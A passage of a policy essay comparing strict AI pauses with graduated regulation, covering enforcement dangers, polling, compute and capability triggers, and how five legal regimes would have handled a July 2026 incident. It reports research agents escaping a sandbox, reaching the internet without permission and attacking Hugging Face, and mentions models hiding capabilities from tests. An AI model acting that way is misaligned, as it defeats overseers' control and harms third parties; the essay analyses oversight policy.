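The Asilomar pause lasted less than a year and involved a small profession that depended on public money. Hardly anyone stood to get rich from the delayed experiments, and researchers could study the danger using weakened bacteria. AI developers, by contrast, have investors and foreign rivals, and a weak model may reveal little about how a much stronger one would behave. Asilomar is a better precedent for graduated regulation than for a long halt, because its precautions varied with the estimated risk and changed as scientists learned more.

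### The dangers of enforcement

Governments would need more powers to enforce a halt if training became easier to hide. At first, inspectors would mostly visit large data centres. Barnett suggests that if developers learned to train models across small clusters, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data and intelligence agencies could search for secret projects. Officials might also keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A government could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents.

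Enforcement could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage these buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would keep the chips in a few places that inspectors could visit, but it would also leave small developers dependent on suppliers such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products of their own.

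A third danger is a monopoly run by governments. Some proposals would place all the most advanced research in one international project, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Finke warns that such a project could become more powerful than any single member, and doubts that many states would want to create it.

The drafters have tried to limit these dangers. Scher and colleagues exempt small clusters and existing models, and give the United States and China a veto each. Plan A relies on public research and competition among many companies. Both groups argue that the present race is also likely to concentrate power. Their safeguards mainly protect countries from each other. They would protect citizens less if both governments wanted more surveillance, so each country would also need courts and legislators able to restrain its own inspectors.

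### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in every party and age group chose "too fast". In 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, and in a YouGov poll 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction. About 60% supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute was then proposing.

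These figures show voters might accept some limits, but someone who thinks AI is developing too fast because they worry about job losses or electricity bills could still oppose a ban. The pollsters also did not ask whether people would give up AI services they already use, or let foreign inspectors into American data centres, in return for a halt. Finke notes that most countries have little polling on limits to AI. Governments would also have to comply with an agreement in places where public opinion has much less influence than it does in the United States.

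## Strict and graduated controls compared

People who want a halt and people who want disclosure laws can agree on every fact about the July 2026 incident. They disagree about how long a government can safely wait for more facts and which mistakes it should prefer to make in the meantime.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Legislators who act early have to guess which systems will cause harm and how, but if they wait until they know, the harm may already have happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should apply SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma" and defends the law as a way to ease it. Developers hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them choose how to manage risks but makes them disclose their evidence, which officials can then check. Legislators can use what they learn to write stronger laws. Singer and colleagues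 consider SB 53 a first step and say California must still ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

California's experience with SB 1047 shows the harm in waiting to regulate AI. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. In 2024, eight of the state's members of Congress opposed it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill, and after the attack on Hugging Face, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said events had proved the critics wrong. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

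In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom warned that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. That objection has held up better than the charge of science fiction, because size has since become a poorer guide to what a model can do. An early law might therefore have brought useful audits but covered the wrong models.

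The dilemma is sharper for people who favour gradual lawmaking but expect rapid progress. In early 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that put "powerful AI" one or two years away and recommended starting with transparency laws, whose results could justify stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this approach would take too long. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California passed SB 53 in September 2025. If a mild law took 34 months, a binding one is unlikely to take less than a year. If a second law took another 34 months from January 2026, it would pass in November 2028, after the one to two years Amodei described.

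Amodei warns in his essay that "overly prescriptive legislation" can become "safety theater", procedures that look strict but protect nobody, and that laws are hard to undo. Forecasts may also be wrong. Jeffrey Ding, who has studied these topics since 2017, told Transformer's readers that people have always said artificial general intelligence was two years away. That is a good reason not to tie a law to a predicted date, but a weaker reason to ignore the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic in October 2026, because it had already happened. Amodei has since asked for legislation to slow development, though not for a pause.

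How hard a mistake is to fix depends on who can change the rule, and a strict rule can be easier to change than a looser one. SB 53's compute threshold stays the same until California's legislature changes it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is far stricter, but it would let the head of an international agency change the training limits immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it by majority vote. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires unanimity for fundamental changes, so mistakes in it could last much longer.

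Waiting can also make later action impossible. Barnett sorts the developments that would weaken governments by how reversible they are. The political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspectors are reversible. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse. Nobody could make researchers forget a better training method, or be sure of deleting every copy of a dangerous model. This suggests that governments should act early where the effects of delay would be permanent and can gather evidence first in other cases, which is a more useful rule than always acting early or always waiting.

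### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is a popular trigger because a developer can calculate it before a run begins and a model cannot disguise it. But it measures the effort put into training rather than the ability of the resulting model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The figure includes training done after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

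California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, their laws would exclude most of the year's Claude models, unless operations that went into an earlier model also count towards its successor. This is an inference, and no official has ruled on it. There may also be exceptions, since Vladimir Nesov guessed in a LessWrong reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

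In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which is twice the rate Scher and colleagues used. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If reaching some level of ability takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes

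*C* / *g*ᵗ

The requirement falls tenfold after ln 10 / ln *g* years. For *g* = 6 that is 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months until a 10²⁶ model needs only 10²⁵ | Months until it needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 | 50 |
| Sixfold | 15 | 31 |
| Sixtyfold | 7 | 13 |

At the sixfold rate, by about March 2028 a developer could stay under the EU's threshold and still match a model that barely counted as a frontier model in California in December 2026. By July 2029 it could do the same under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, which was meant to stop such models altogether. A fixed threshold also permits more capable models every year. A developer that stayed just below 10²⁶ operations could in two years build a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ today.

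This arithmetic probably exaggerates what small projects can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A hidden project with a few chips would then gain much less than the headline rate suggests. California's threshold remains a concern, however, because the leading companies work at the scale where the gains appear.

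On LessWrong, one commenter concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that a pause like Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped, because secret projects would need less compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the *dangerous* abilities require, which the disclosure does not settle. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on a company's total research compute could therefore slow the company down even if a cap on any single training run did not.

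### Triggers based on what a model can do

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan describes a proposal in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

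Better algorithms would not weaken a limit based on pretraining loss, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort put into it. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a company could keep improving a model's skills, such as hacking, without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

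Testing for dangerous abilities addresses what people fear more directly, and it has already led a company to pause some work. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security controls. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself and decided when its controls were good enough to resume.

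Capability tests can fail because a model recognises them and hides what it can do, or because they become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, and that METR could not measure much further without new tasks. If a law had set its trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have applied it until someone wrote harder tests. Barnett adds that the same model can do more if it runs for longer, so a developer could test a model for an hour, find nothing alarming and then use it for a week.

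A developer's revenue is much easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying. For this reason, a California Assembly committee at one stage amended SB 53 to set the threshold at $100 million a year. The final law sets it at $500 million. But revenue doesn't measure whether a company's models are dangerous. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers has no revenue, and as training becomes cheaper, more small developers will be able to build powerful models.

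Any rule that starts at release does not cover models that companies keep for themselves. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rule for internal models would have to start during training, or when the company first uses the model.

Someone outside the company would also need to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative in its October assessment, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing everything could speed up the race that the evidence is supposed to help control. Developers could instead report to a regulator in confidence, though the public must then trust officials to act on reports it cannot read. California already does this,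 and its legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law.

Compute and revenue are the best triggers for deciding which developers to inspect, because neither depends on how a model behaves during testing. Inspection findings are a better basis for deciding what those developers must do.

### The July incident under five regimes

The table shows what each of five sets of rules would have required of OpenAI if all had been in full force since the start of 2026. Only the statement about incident reporting in California comes from officials. The rest is inference from the rules' texts, and for the British bill it also assumes that enough of the work took place in the United Kingdom for the law to apply.

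| Rules | Before the attack | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | No incident report |
| EU AI Act | Test and secure models on the market, probably not the internal research model | Nothing | Perhaps report a serious incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Stop developing more advanced models | Accept federal monitoring | Face prosecution if a court counted the model as superintelligent |
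| British bill | Take precautions against improving hacking skills | Stop, if the Home Secretary ordered it | Face prosecution if the work met the tests for an offence |
| MIRI's agreement | Not train the research model | Nothing, if the agents ran on an older model | Pause further training if inspectors ordered it |

California's law failed to require a report of the attack, though incident reporting is the task it should have done best. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover a test that injured nobody. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law uses "catastrophic" only for risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The office said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity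 incident reportable.

Older legal powers filled part of the gap. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

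A wider definition of an incident would have helped more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the attack had been reportable, California would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report it. But OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, almost a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials would still have needed to understand the report and have the power to act on it.

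Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's audits might have found that OpenAI was not monitoring agents during these tests. Its shutdown requirement would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time but did not know it needed to.

The same ignorance would have limited the stricter rules during the attack. The British draft lets the Home Secretary order a company to stop using a system, and a federal department in Washington might have had inspectors watching, but neither the Home Secretary nor the inspectors could have acted without an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised one in time. Of the measures proposed since, live monitoring is therefore the most likely to have stopped the attack once the tests had begun, and it is compatible with both strict and graduated controls.

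Strict rules would have made the most difference before the attack. The research model behind most of it almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, since DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded that in 2025, so OpenAI could not have built it under MIRI's agreement. Even a smaller model would have been subject to inspection. The treaty draft on the book's website lets inspectors obtain copies of a model during training and pause the run if they see worrying behaviour. OpenAI later found that its agents' probing had increased over one training run, a warning sign of the kind these inspectors would look for.

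MIRI's agreement would still have allowed OpenAI to run thousands of agents on an older model, with the model's filters off and no monitoring. A less capable model would have been less likely to break in, but the mistakes in the test's design would have been the same. Preventing those mistakes requires measures from graduated regulation, such as security standards and outside checks.

### What each approach costs when it is wrong

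| Approach | Is the danger real? | Main cost | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | Yes | Useful systems arrive later; the danger remains if others cheat | Governments can lift a halt, but not recover the lives lost to delay |
| Strict controls | No | Medicine and growth arrive later; governments gain intrusive powers | As above, and governments may keep the powers |
| Graduated regulation | Yes | People may lose control before the rules tighten | Not if the loss is permanent |
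| Graduated regulation | No | Companies pay for tests and reports; some releases come later | Mostly, by repealing the rules |

Many people prefer strict controls because of the third row. But Christiano and Carlsmith expect weaker systems to fail visibly first, as they did in July. How reassuring this is depends on whether governments would have time to respond.

The second row matters more than supporters of a halt sometimes acknowledge. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back the state's aerospace industry. OpenAI had an obvious interest in light rules, and a year later it wanted California's rules strengthened. But if the danger is small, the loss is still real, and some of it falls on patients who die before a treatment arrives.

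It may also be hard to discover that a halt was unnecessary, because nobody would build the system that might have proved safe or be able to identify the patients it would have saved. A government that tightens its rules too slowly, by contrast, may get a warning from a near miss. Strict controls therefore need a research programme that could show when to lift them. Without one, a formally reversible halt could last for decades. If the danger is real, that research also makes the halt worthwhile.

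The choice also depends on whether other countries join. A national ban could have the drawbacks listed in the first row while the dangerous work moved abroad. National transparency rules would produce evidence even if no other country copied them. Strict controls therefore look best when governments can agree and check each other's compliance, and when there is little time to learn from failures. If either condition fails, the case for graduated regulation is stronger.

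### A prepared power to pause

Governments could start with graduated controls and switch to strict ones later. If they prepared the means to stop development while letting it continue, a halt would take days to begin instead of years.

Alongside the British ban, Sobel proposes a power of this kind in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which urges the House of Lords to take up an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI. Sobel regards the power as necessary but limited, because a superintelligent system might be more capable than the engineers and security services trying to stop it. The power is most useful before AI reaches that point, while people can still switch it off.

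Graduated controls would need someone to raise the alarm. Barnett suggests that governments could station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. The controls would also need to limit officials, who might otherwise use an emergency to favour one company or prolong a pause indefinitely. A national law could borrow a rule from the draft treaty, under which emergency changes lapse after thirty days without a vote. The treaty's drafters do not recommend settling for steps that merely keep a halt possible, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

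Josh Becker's California bill, SB 27, goes further. The bill, which legislators received on 7 December 2026, would leave AI development legal but restrict its speed, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would cap the share of computing power that companies could devote to AI research, require them to spend a minimum on safety and security, and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. The state might also be able to limit how fast or how far capabilities advance, and decide when to change those limits.

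SB 27 could therefore work as graduated regulation or as something close to a pause, depending on where officials set the limits. Mowshowitz supports it but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable. The flexibility that lets a regulator correct a mistake also gives companies a reason to lobby constantly, and a single state cannot stop them from moving research elsewhere.

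### Bans on narrow activities

Another combination would prohibit a few activities outright and regulate everything else gradually. The leading candidate for prohibition is unsupervised self-improvement. Kaplan, the chief scientist of one AI developer, accepts this aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The British draft would make much automated AI research a crime.

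A ban like this targets the activity most likely to shorten the time for learning from failures, without stopping a hospital or a small software company from using AI. It also does not depend on the size of a training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that could help enforce it: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic offers these figures as public information and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

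Defining supervision is the hard part. A researcher who approved one experiment a minute would approve 480 in an eight-hour day and understand very few of them. A useful rule would have to require a test of whether the people in charge could notice and stop a serious problem. Inspectors might, for example, plant faults in some experiments and count how many the staff catch.

Support for such a ban extends to people who disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. In the scenario *AI 2027*, automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world at the pace of earlier technologies. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They agree that alignment remains unsolved, so safety cannot rest on training alone. They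 want developers to be transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to build the capacity to track AI progress. They would also keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, while still helping useful AI spread through the economy.

They expected AI to score near the maximum on most standard tests by 2028, as it already does on many. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine work until at least 2029, which fits the poor results of leading models on Epoch AI's own tasks. But their agreement covers only the period before strong artificial general intelligence, and they disagree about how long that period will last. A ban on *unmonitored* self-improvement also does not settle what a government should do if the monitors report that AI is improving itself rapidly and nobody has yet found anything wrong.
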